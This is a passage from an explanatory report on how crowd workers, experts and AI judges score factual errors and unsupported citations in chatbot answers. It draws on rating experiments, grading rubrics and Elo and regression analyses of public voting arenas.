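Every kind of answer starts with an Elo rating of 1000. After each comparison, its rating changes by 32 × (actual score − expected score). The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected score comes from the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier, with one point on a reward model's scale equal to about 174 Elo points. If two answers have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The order of the comparisons affects the result, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times with the comparisons shuffled.

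Crowd workers' comparisons gave correct 100-word answers a rating of 1091 and answers with one minor error 1074. The 17-point gap implies that the correct answer should win about 52% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Experts' ratings were 1162 and 1137, which implies about 54%. If raters ignored the error completely, the figure would be 50%.

The same calculation gives the implied win rate of a correct 100-word answer against other kinds:

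| Opponent | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% | 82% | 75% |
| Bad grammar | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Correct, but half the length | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

The first row is the most relevant to side-claims but also the least certain. Each kind of answer appeared in 880 of the crowd workers' comparisons but only about 33 of the experts'. By a rough calculation, chance would typically move a crowd workers' rating by about 10 points and an experts' rating by about 50, so neither the 17-point gap nor the 25-point gap is clearly different from zero. Among the 50-word answers, crowd workers rated those with one minor error above the correct ones, at 1002 against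 970.

GPT-4 also wrote each version from scratch, so two answers to the same question differed in more than the error. The ideal test would change "Physics" to "Chemistry" and nothing else.

The crowd workers probably missed the errors rather than noticing and forgiving them. If they had noticed them, they should have penalised major errors much more than minor ones, but an answer with three minor errors scored 1032 and one with three major errors scored 1025. It is hard to imagine someone noticing the advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress and treating it as minor. The crowd workers were also fairly lenient about bad grammar, which anyone can see without checking facts, so some of them were probably choosing almost at random. That would shrink all the differences between their scores. Even so, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points with these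 raters, about seven times as much as adding one minor error did.

The experts noticed errors, at least when there were several, but length could still outweigh a mistake. They gave a 100-word answer with one minor error a score of 1137 and a correct 50-word answer 1029, so the longer answer would be expected to win about 65% of the time. This preference may be reasonable, because the longer answer also contains more correct advice, which a reader might value despite the error. In training, though, it would reward guessing, as in the earlier Rayleigh example.

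The AI judges were more decisive and had different priorities. GPT-4 rated correct answers in bad English (771) below answers with major errors in good English (861), while the experts rated the correct answers much higher (1108 against 892). The clearest case of an error being outweighed is in GPT-4's explanations, where Wu and Aji found that it sometimes pointed out major errors in a long answer but still preferred it to a short correct one.

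### Rating accuracy on its own

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on which answer in each pair was more accurate, which was more helpful and which was better written. Separating the verdicts should help if raters notice errors but let other qualities outweigh them, though not much if raters miss the errors.

Rating accuracy separately helped a good deal with GPT-4. In the overall comparison, GPT-4 rated 100-word answers with one minor error far above correct 50-word answers (1415 against 1096). On accuracy alone, the short correct answers scored slightly higher (1158 against 1120), so GPT-4 had evidently been able to detect many of the errors all along. On helpfulness, one minor error made almost no difference to a 100-word answer, which scored 1378 with it and 1384 without.

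The improvement depended on asking about accuracy in a separate prompt. When Wu and Aji put all three questions into one prompt, GPT-4 again rated the longer answers with one minor error as more accurate than the short correct ones, by 1221 to 1146, so telling it to consider accuracy separately was evidently not enough.

Crowd workers' ratings hardly changed when they were asked only which answer was more accurate. They rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with several major errors at 955. They also rated 100-word answers with three minor errors as slightly more accurate than those with one. Since they were judging only accuracy, the problem must have been in how they read or checked the answers. Experts separated correct answers from those with one minor error more clearly than before (1180 against 1090), but they still rated answers with one minor error as more accurate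 than short answers with none.

### How much a factual error costs in an overall score

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied what raters care about by looking at which errors went with low overall scores in 900 texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or taken from human-written references. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. A second group scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The study collected 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

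A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score:

score ≈ a − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Each e is 1 if the first group marked that error and 0 if they didn't, and a is the predicted score of a text with no errors. Each w is the number of points that error takes off the predicted score if the other errors stay the same. For example, if the weight for factual errors were 0.3 (an invented figure), a text that would otherwise score 4.0 would score 3.7. Ordinary regression picks the weights that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. Hosking and colleagues used Lasso, a version that adds a penalty for the total size of the weights. This makes a weight exactly zero unless including that kind of error improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

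Six of the ten kinds of error kept a weight above zero. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and "inconsistency" (misrepresenting something in the user's request) had much smaller ones. The small weight for factual errors can't be due to Lasso's tendency to shrink the weights of rare errors, because the first group marked factual errors in about 6% of texts and refusals in only about 2%.

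The low weight for factual errors mixes raters who missed an error with raters who saw it and didn't much mind, and the regression can't separate the two. The people giving scores had no instruction to check facts, and they couldn't penalise an error they hadn't noticed, whereas a refusal is obvious to everyone. Hosking and colleagues also did not distinguish errors in a text's main point from errors in its details. In a sloe gin recipe, the wrong quantity of gin and a wrong date for the drink's invention would each count as one factual error. The low weight could be an average of a heavy penalty for errors in the main point and no penalty for errors in the details.

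One check suggests that raters don't judge factuality independently of a text's other qualities. Some pairs included a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly scored this text below the other one more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced texts as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge factuality regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a general impression first and then found errors to match. If so, raters may overlook false side-claims when the main answer is good.

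### Confident errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, or to use simple or complex language. They collected 7,200 annotations on 1,500 texts, and then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of texts with a factual error were:

| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the researchers |
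|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages come from only about 50 to 60 texts each, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between the crowd workers and the researchers is much less likely to be chance.

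Hosking and colleagues probably widened the gap by the way they combined the ratings. In the first experiment, four people judged each text and the majority judgment counted, so if only one of them caught a wrong date, the text was still recorded as correct. The second experiment had a similar set-up.

This was a failure to notice errors, because finding them was the crowd workers' whole task. Their instructions included checking facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking two texts, and a median of just over £13 an hour across the experiments, which works out at under three minutes a pair. That is too little time to look up many dates while also checking for repetition, relevance and formatting.

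Texts rated as more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't establish that confidence causes approval, because better answers may sound more confident. If confidence does raise scores, training on them would reward the style in which raters are worst at spotting mistakes. Raters would then be less likely to penalise a wrong prize stated flatly ("won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Chemistry") than a hedged "I think it was Physics". A later section describes raters whom a chatbot misled more often after training.

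### What happens when the error is in the main answer

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found larger penalties than Wu and Aji did. They showed 419 people GPT-3.5's answers to general questions. Each person saw six true answers, six with subtle fabrications and six with blatant ones. For each answer, people could click "like", "dislike" or "share", and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

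People liked 71% of the true answers, 52% of those with minor fabrications and 34% of those with major ones. The average accuracy ratings were 3.99, 3.21 and 2.43, respectively. People called only 29% of the answers with minor fabrications inaccurate, but they still liked these answers considerably less often than the true ones.

The results probably differ from Wu and Aji's because Nahar and colleagues used "minor" to mean hard to spot. In their example, the true answer is that something is white, the minor version changes this to a "pale violet hue", and the major version changes it to neon green, so even the minor version changes the main claim. They also kept only questions for which two language models agreed that the true answer did not follow from the false versions. An answer that explains Rayleigh scattering correctly but gets the prize wrong might have failed that test, because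 most of the true answer would still follow from it. The study is therefore good evidence that people penalise false answers, including some they can't confidently identify as false, but weak evidence about side-claims.

Half the participants saw a warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information. The warning raised detection of minor fabrications from 25% to 32% and of major ones from 48% to 57%, without making people more suspicious of true answers. It also led to more dislikes of the fabricated answers but had no clear effect on likes. Some people may have doubted an answer's accuracy but liked it anyway for its tone or topic, so a like may not mean that they missed the error.

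### Lay readers and specialists

Knowledge of the subject makes a large difference in medicine. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ran three experiments with about 100 lay people each. In one, participants judged 95% of accurate GPT-3 answers to be valid, compared with 87% of GPT-3 answers that doctors had classed as low in accuracy and only 81% of answers written by doctors. The answers averaged about 40 words, and the low-accuracy ones may have been wrong in their main advice, so lay readers may have missed errors much more serious than a wrong prize.

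Doctors judging answers meant for other doctors did better. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from physicians at a German hospital's advice service with ChatGPT-3.5's answers to the same 70 real questions about drug treatment. Three of the researchers, with one, four and 23 years of experience, judged the answers without knowing who had written them. All three found factual errors more often in the chatbot's answers and preferred the physicians'. The least experienced gave the physicians' answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and the chatbot's a median of 2.

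These judges could often tell which answers came from the chatbot, and that may have influenced them. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, doctors who didn't know the source of the answers saw no significant difference in accuracy between AI and human ones, but doctors who knew the source rated the AI answers lower. So what looks like expert fact-checking could partly be distrust of machines, though distrust alone is unlikely to have led Krichevsky's judges to identify specific errors.

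In Sachdeva, Song and colleagues' *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), people with degrees across seven subjects compared GPT-4's answers with popular Reddit answers to 698 questions and marked the faulty passages. One question asked why some countries can't make nuclear weapons. The Reddit answer correctly said that the difficulty is getting enough of a rare form of uranium, but added that uranium is fairly rare. The expert, who had been instructed to look for faults, marked this side-claim as false.

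It is less clear whether such errors affected the experts' choices. They preferred GPT-4's answers 81% of the time, although some of those answers cited web pages that didn't exist. The Reddit answers had faults too, such as wandering off topic, and Sachdeva and colleagues did not estimate how much each kind of fault affected the choices. On a subset that several experts judged, their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In physics it was 0.01. If specialists agree that little about which answer is better, a small penalty for one wrong detail would be very hard to detect in their votes.

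### Time, tools and the cost of reporting an error

No one seems to have published a repeat of Wu and Aji's experiment using long answers from 2025 or 2026 models. Recent studies have mostly measured whether people can find errors, rather than how much they penalise the errors they find. The results suggest that raters working under time pressure often miss errors.

Deep research reports, which an AI system writes at length after searching the web, are the most demanding case. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) hid claims with known answers among other claims from reports in researchers' own specialities. PhD-level specialists working without AI help classified only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence that AI checkers had gathered. Verifying one claim could take hours, and one report could contain hundreds of claims.

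*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that the people who first checked the answers missed both major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed. An AI judge found additional errors for the reviewers to consider, but the first human check was still needed.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI judges with fact-checking tools made the known correct choice between long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that time limits and fatigue may have held the humans back, which is plausible, but it doesn't test either explanation.

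Some raters barely read long texts. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes spending almost £800 on crowd workers to judge summaries of long documents. The researchers screened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and easy to see. Only 24% passed. Hosking's raters, by contrast, nearly always marked down a text written for a different prompt. But a completely irrelevant text is hard to miss, so passing that check is weak evidence that someone reads every sentence.

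Raters who do read may take length as a sign of quality. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which also helped errors go unnoticed. Side-claims can therefore benefit a long answer both by making it look thorough and by giving the rater more to check.

Even a rater who spots an error may not report it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures and told them that an AI had extracted the figures from tables in company reports. Half only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to enter the correct ones. Those asked for corrections marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more incorrect ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

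Requiring corrections also had a benefit, because people raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues allowed for participants' characteristics. For training a chatbot, however, missed errors and false alarms have different consequences. A rater who accepts a wrong figure trains the model to treat it as correct, and the data don't show whether the rater missed the error or noticed it and accepted it anyway.

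The task involved one number in one table, so it was quite different from comparing two long answers. But the same incentive could arise wherever only those who report an error have to do extra work. NVIDIA's raters have to write a reason whichever answer they choose, so mentioning a wrong prize takes little more effort than mentioning clear prose, although looking up the prize takes much more work.

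## What grading instructions say about minor errors

A rater who notices that an answer gives the wrong field for Rayleigh's Nobel Prize, which was in Physics, still has to decide how much to lower the score. Written grading instructions often specify the penalty, and some set a small one or none. A rater who gives a high score to an answer with a false side-claim may therefore be following the instructions.

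There are roughly three kinds of rules for judging accuracy. Strict rules fail an answer that contains any false statement, graded rules deduct points according to how serious the error is, and reference-match rules compare the answer with one already known to be correct.

### Strict rules

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions from language models, has the best-known strict rule. An answer is truthful if and only if it "avoids asserting a false statement". This applies however small or irrelevant the falsehood is, so the Rayleigh answer fails. In practice the rule is a little softer, because the researchers gave each statement a truth score between 0 and 1 and then applied a cut-off.

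A model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so Lin and colleagues score informativeness separately. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%. The Rayleigh answer would count as informative but untruthful.

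DeepMind used a different kind of strict rule for GopherCite, a system that backs up each answer with a quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, told raters to mark an answer as "supported" only if the quotation convinced them that "the whole answer is true". If they needed any other information, the answer failed. The Rayleigh answer would therefore fail if its quotation covered scattering but not the prize, even if the answer named the right prize.

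Raters don't have to search for evidence under this rule, because the system has to supply it. A supported answer can still be false, since a web page can be wrong or a quotation misleading. Raters then used this verdict along with other criteria to choose the answer they preferred, so they could still prefer an unsupported one.

### Graded rules

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten AI judges, each scoring one quality of an answer. The truthfulness judge scored answers from 0 to 4, and one false "core claim" limited the score to 0.9. Answers with "minor errors that affect nuance" got 2.0 to 2.9, answers with accurate core claims got 3.0 to 3.9, and a 4.0 required "no identifiable inaccuracies".

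The wrong prize doesn't affect the explanation of the sky's colour, so the Rayleigh answer would probably score between 3.0 and 3.9. But a judge could defend a much lower score, because the bottom band also covers answers that fabricate "data, citations, or events", with no exception for unimportant ones. That band also includes unsafe medical misinformation, so the answer with the wrong paracetamol dose would fall in it, even though the dose was not central to the question.

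If the truthfulness judge took off half a point for the prize, a simple average of the ten judges would fall by 0.05. Another judge scored explanatory depth, including examples and contextual details, and half a point more from that judge would cancel the penalty. Sprejer and colleagues also trained models to weight the judges. Truthfulness ranked among the most important and explanatory depth among the least, which suggests a larger penalty than in the simple average. However, they measured importance by statistical significance, which doesn't show how many points an error takes off, and the preferences the models learned to predict came from an AI model playing 14 different characters.

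*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) uses a five-point scale for AI judges that has a similar ambiguity. A truthful answer with "minor imprecision" gets 4, while an answer with "both correct and incorrect content" gets 3. The Rayleigh answer fits either description. Naming the field as "chemistry" is wrong rather than imprecise, so a literal reading favours 3, but many judges would presumably consider 4 fairer.

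A one-point deduction is also small compared with the judges' own errors. Four small open models, judging without an answer key, gave known-correct answers an average score of only 3.91. When Guerra and colleagues showed them the correct answer, that average rose to 4.90, and the average for known-wrong answers fell from 2.32 to 1.60. Larger models would probably do better without the key. But even a good key might not help with the Rayleigh answer, because a key about the colour of the sky need not mention his prize.

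### Rules that compare an answer with a reference

Many tests of factual accuracy rely on such a key, usually called a reference answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of using one. Some researchers count an answer as correct if enough of its wording overlaps with the reference. Others have asked GPT-4 whether the two answers mean the same thing, without asking it to verify anything else.

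Suppose the reference says only that air scatters blue light more strongly than red because blue light has a shorter wavelength. A judge looking for the same main point could pass the Rayleigh answer without considering the prize. A stricter rule requires the reference to support every claim. The Rayleigh answer then fails for saying "Chemistry", but a corrected answer saying "Physics" also fails, because the reference doesn't mention that either. Under each rule, the two answers get the same verdict, so the verdicts don't train a model to name the right prize.

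Some rules combine a reference with graded penalties. In Wu, Li and colleagues' *AuthTrace* (2026), a test based on essays by Chinese writers, an AI judge scores answers from 0 to 3 against a list of required claims. A few sentences of background don't lower the score, but factual errors in the extra material should. However, the judge's checklist covers incorrect statements that contradict the required claims. The wrong prize contradicts none of them, so the judge would need general knowledge to catch it.

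The table applies these rules to three versions of the blue-sky answer. It assumes that the evaluator knows which prize Rayleigh won, and that the reference and any quoted evidence cover only the scattering. The graded scores are approximate.

| Rule | Wrong prize | Right prize | No aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false statements (Lin and colleagues) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Quotation must support the whole answer (Menick and colleagues) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
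| Truthfulness, 0–4 (Sprejer and colleagues) | 3.0–3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Factual quality, 1–5 (Guerra and colleagues) | 3 or 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Same main point as the reference | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reference must support every claim | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Required claims, 0–3 (Wu and colleagues) | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Correcting the claim about Rayleigh's prize improves the result in only four of the seven rows. The correction may not improve any of them if the evaluator doesn't know or check which prize he won.

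### How much the definition of an error matters

Valjakka and colleagues measured how many verdicts depend on the definition. They compared two rules for labelling an answer as a hallucination, the usual term for a false or made-up statement by a language model:

- Reference faithfulness: the answer is a hallucination if the reference fails to support any of its claims.
- Factual correctness: the answer is a hallucination if any claim contradicts the reference, or if any specific detail, such as a name or date, is false.

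An answer with a false detail, such as "Paris, founded in 1887" when the question asks for the capital of France, fails under both rules. The rules differ on true additions, which only the faithfulness rule prohibits.

Three small language models each answered 300 questions, giving 900 answers. One person labelled all of them for factual correctness, checking the reference first, then Wikipedia or a web search if the reference didn't settle a claim. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them. GPT-5-mini then judged all 900 answers using each definition, in prompts of similar length and layout.

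Switching between the faithfulness and factual definitions of hallucination reversed 29.6% of the judge's verdicts. The judge labelled about 73% of the answers as hallucinations under the faithfulness definition and 44% under the factual definition, which is close to the human figure of 45%. Adding a step-by-step decision procedure to the factual definition changed only 4.3% of the verdicts. True side-claims seem to explain much of the difference between the definitions. Removing elaborations from a set of answers reduced the share of correct answers wrongly rejected under the faithfulness definition from 52.9% to 23.2%.

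A published hallucination rate also depends on the judge, because judges can apply the same definition differently. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled about 99% of one model's answers as hallucinations, while Claude Opus 4.7 labelled about 54%, near the human figure of 51%. The prompt told both judges to treat the reference as true and ignore outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed this instruction more literally, although the researchers didn't establish why the two differed.

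All seven AI judges in the study passed a simple check that included a correct answer with a false detail added, so they could follow the factual rule in an easy case. On real answers, the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator about 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but about 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Many chatbot answers are longer than the answers in this second group.

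### What laboratories have told human raters

OpenAI published part of its rating instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked answers by overall quality. For the rankings used to train its reward model, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". It had not used that order in training because it raised difficult design questions, such as when a model should refuse to answer.

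Under the training instructions, a rater who found the Rayleigh aside interesting could rank the answer above a plain explanation even after spotting the mistake. Under the evaluation instructions, the rater would usually rank the plain explanation higher. There was an exception if the less truthful answer was "much more helpful", was "only slightly less truthful" and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Naming the wrong prize makes the Rayleigh answer only slightly less truthful, but the aside hardly makes it much more helpful than the plain explanation. The Rayleigh answer would qualify for the exception, and rank higher, if the other answer vaguely mentioned "the atmosphere and stuff". The paracetamol answer would not qualify, because it gives medical information.

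The extracts OpenAI published from its grading instructions tell raters to mark down "clearly false information about the world", and give the example of a claim that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. They don't tell raters to look facts up, so a careful rater could follow them and still miss a minor error, such as the name of the wrong prize.

For an earlier system that searched the web, OpenAI asked contractors to read answers much more closely. According to *WebGPT* (2021), they rated how well supported each claim was and how relevant it was to the question. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. Contractors then compared the two answers on several points, including unsupported information, before "weighing everything up" in one rating of overall usefulness. Under this procedure, a contractor would have to consider the claim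 about the prize separately, but would decide how much it counted in the final rating. The contractor could also give credit for helpful additional information that didn't directly answer the question.

NVIDIA's 2025 instructions, described earlier, fall between these two approaches because they encourage web searches but don't require them. Cost is probably one reason not to require a search for every claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotation cost about $7.50 per claim when annotators had to find evidence and record the passage they relied on. At that price, checking an answer with 22 claims would cost $165, and checking both answers in 40,000 pairs, roughly the size of NVIDIA's dataset, would cost about $13 million. Raters could avoid most of this cost by checking only claims that looked doubtful, but then they would have no reason to check the Rayleigh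 claim, which looks ordinary.

### How much a small slip should cost

The case for leniency is that people want useful answers. Someone who wonders why the sky is blue is better served by a good explanation that names the wrong prize than by a vague one with no errors. A strict pass-or-fail rule also loses information, because an answer with one wrong date gets the same mark as an answer that is wrong throughout. As the earlier calculation showed, the longer an otherwise good answer is, the more likely it is to fail because of a single error.

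A lenient rule requires evaluators to agree on which claims are minor. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, annotators labelled claims for importance as well as accuracy. When two other people relabelled 50 of the claims, all three importance labels matched for 96% of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that clear definitions can make judgements of importance fairly consistent.

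The case for strictness is that readers can't tell which details are safe to trust. The chatbot states the physics and the prize with equal confidence, and a reader who needs the answer is unlikely to know enough to spot the error. The evaluator also can't know which details the reader will use. A student might ask about the sky and then repeat the claim about Rayleigh in an essay, where the error matters much more.

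The two arguments are compatible. The Rayleigh answer can deserve a good mark and the corrected version a better one, and a graded rule can give both marks. The important thing for training is that correcting the error about the prize reliably raises the score, even slightly. Reference-match rules often don't raise it at all. Graded rules can also fail to raise it reliably if judges disagree by more than the deduction, as they easily could on a scale where the same answer fits both 3 and 4.

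Guessing may still be worthwhile if the penalty is small, as in the earlier scoring example. Lin and colleagues score truthfulness and informativeness separately, which makes the trade-off between them visible. A developer who needs a single reward still has to decide how many interesting true details make up for one false one.

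## What public votes on AI answers show about unsupported details

Visitors to public comparison sites ask whatever they like, read two answers from unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer, with no grading rules. The sites use the votes to rank chatbots, and some developers also train on them, as NVIDIA did with votes from LMArena. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, warns that these rankings measure preference and don't directly measure accuracy.

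Because checking every claim takes so much work, researchers have mostly studied citations, the links or references an answer gives for its claims. A language model can judge whether a cited page supports a claim. If voters mark down answers whose citations don't support the claims, they are paying at least some attention to whether the details are sound.

### Estimating the effect of one feature

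A vote records which answer won but not why. To look for reasons, researchers extend the Bradley–Terry formula. Each chatbot gets an overall strength s, and the formula also includes differences between the two answers in features such as length or number of citations:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(s_A − s_B) + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …]))

Here d₁ might be how much longer A is than B, and d₂ how many more citations A has. The coefficients (the γs) are the values that best fit the votes. A positive coefficient means answers with more of a feature win more often than the other terms would predict. Researchers usually rescale the differences first, so one unit is roughly a typical difference between two answers rather than one word or one citation. If a feature's coefficient is 0.29 and the answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage in that feature raises A's chance of winning from 50%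 to about 57%.

The regression includes strength terms because a good chatbot may also write long answers, and without those terms the estimated effect of length would include the effect of the chatbot's other qualities. Features can also be correlated with one another. According to *What Wins a Vote?*, longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so a regression that ignores formatting could exaggerate the effect of length. Anything the researchers didn't measure can distort the results in the same way. The coefficients are therefore associations, and changing a feature might not change the votes.

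### Search Arena

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of citations and votes by the general public, *Search Arena*. They let visitors compare chatbots that search the web before answering, and collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and wrote in about 70 languages. About a fifth of the requests were for a simple fact, and the rest were for things like recommendations, analysis or help with a problem.

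To study whether citations supported the claims they were attached to, the researchers took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request. After discarding links they couldn't open, they had 780 conversations and more than 20,000 web pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims, paired each claim with its link, read the linked page and labelled the pair "support", "irrelevant" or "contradict". People checked some of the labels. The researchers then counted the pairs with each label in every answer and put the counts into the regression.

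Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with more votes to almost the same extent, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. If the claim about Rayleigh's prize linked to a page that explains scattering but doesn't mention the prize, that citation would count as irrelevant. On these figures, it would help the answer about as much as a link to a biography that confirms the claim.

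Answer length may distort that comparison. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and Search Arena's users liked long answers, with a coefficient of 0.334 for length. Miroyan and colleagues don't mention holding length fixed when they compared the three kinds of citation, so part of the 0.29 and the 0.27 may reflect a preference for length. Length could also hide a penalty for contradicting citations. If those citations also come with longer answers, voters might dislike the contradictions but like the length, and the two effects would cancel. Contradicting citations may also have been too rare for the regression to detect an effect.

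The "irrelevant" label covers mistakes that vary widely in severity. The researchers read examples and found invented connections and loosely related sources, but also claims that went only slightly beyond what the cited page said. A voter who opened the link could reasonably have accepted some of those claims.

Other results from the site also suggest that accuracy doesn't explain why some chatbots won more votes than others. Miroyan and colleagues gave ten of the chatbots 500 short factual questions, and all ten got between 89% and 93% right. GPT-4o mini with search scored 91.2% but won only 29.3% of its votes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with search scored 90.6% and won 66.7%. These questions test main claims, so the scores don't measure how accurate the chatbots' asides were.

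Miroyan and colleagues also compared one Gemini model with and without web search on the ordinary chat site, hiding the citations so that they couldn't sway voters. Over 544 comparisons, neither version had a clear lead, but people preferred the version with search for factual questions. The researchers think this is because its answers typically contained more exact dates, names and figures. Voters may have been rewarding accuracy, or they may have been rewarding specific details whether or not those details were right.

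### SciArena

Researchers voting on scientific answers behaved differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. The researchers asked questions about the scientific literature, such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to study. For each question, the site retrieved up to 30 passages from papers and gave the same passages to two models, which wrote answers with citations.

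The model o4-mini then labelled the citations in 3,000 of these comparisons. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155. The researchers combined irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category, which had a coefficient of −0.154. A one-unit increase in that category lowered an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 46%.

| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | General public | Trained researchers |
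| Questions | Anything that might need a web search | Scientific literature |
| Sample with labelled citations | About 780 conversations | 3,000 votes |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154 (with irrelevant) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length of answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

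The most obvious explanation is a difference in expertise. A researcher who asks about RNA may have already read the cited paper, and can notice a misuse of it without looking it up. Someone using a search engine usually doesn't know the answer yet. This fits the rating experiments described earlier, in which specialists noticed errors that lay readers missed.

But the sites differ in other ways that could matter as much. On SciArena, Zhao and colleagues removed bold text, bullet points and other formatting, so voters had less to judge besides the content. Both models also worked from the same passages, so differences in their citations reflected how they used the sources, not which search engine they had. On Search Arena, extra citations might partly indicate a more thorough search. The SciArena result also combines two labels, and the researchers who voted may have disliked only the contradictions.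 In that case, the two studies disagree less than the table suggests.

The lower coefficient for length is probably part of the same difference. If voters care less about length, an answer gains less from padding and the citations that come with it. Even so, the penalty for unsupported citations on SciArena was only slightly larger than the reward for length. At face value, these coefficients mean that an answer one unit longer than its rival, with one more unit of unsupported citations, would do about as well.

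### A second look at the same votes

In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with Shannon's formula:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer with four citations scores 2 if each is to a different paper and 0 if all are to the same one. The regression also allowed different baselines for chatbots, subjects and question types, and it included length and the amount of content that the other answer lacked.

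An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues had found a small positive effect for the number of citations in the SciArena votes. The two results can be reconciled, because when diversity is held fixed, an answer with more citations is mostly citing the same sources again, and readers may find that tiresome.

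The effect of length also changed and was no longer significant, but a typical increase in unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 points. SciArena's voters may therefore have liked the extra material in long answers rather than length itself. That material can include side-claims, such as an aside about Rayleigh's Nobel Prize. The measure of unique content compares wording and meaning but not truth, so wrongly saying that he won the prize in Chemistry would count as much as correctly saying Physics.

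Hou and colleagues also studied 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, where the judges were people with PhD-level training. Some answers had numbered citations with no entry in the reference list, or entries that were never cited. A typical increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. The penalty may have been so large because readers can see a missing reference without knowing the subject. However, every comparison was between the same two chatbots, and if one of them produced most of the mismatches, the judges may have disliked that chatbot's answers for other reasons.

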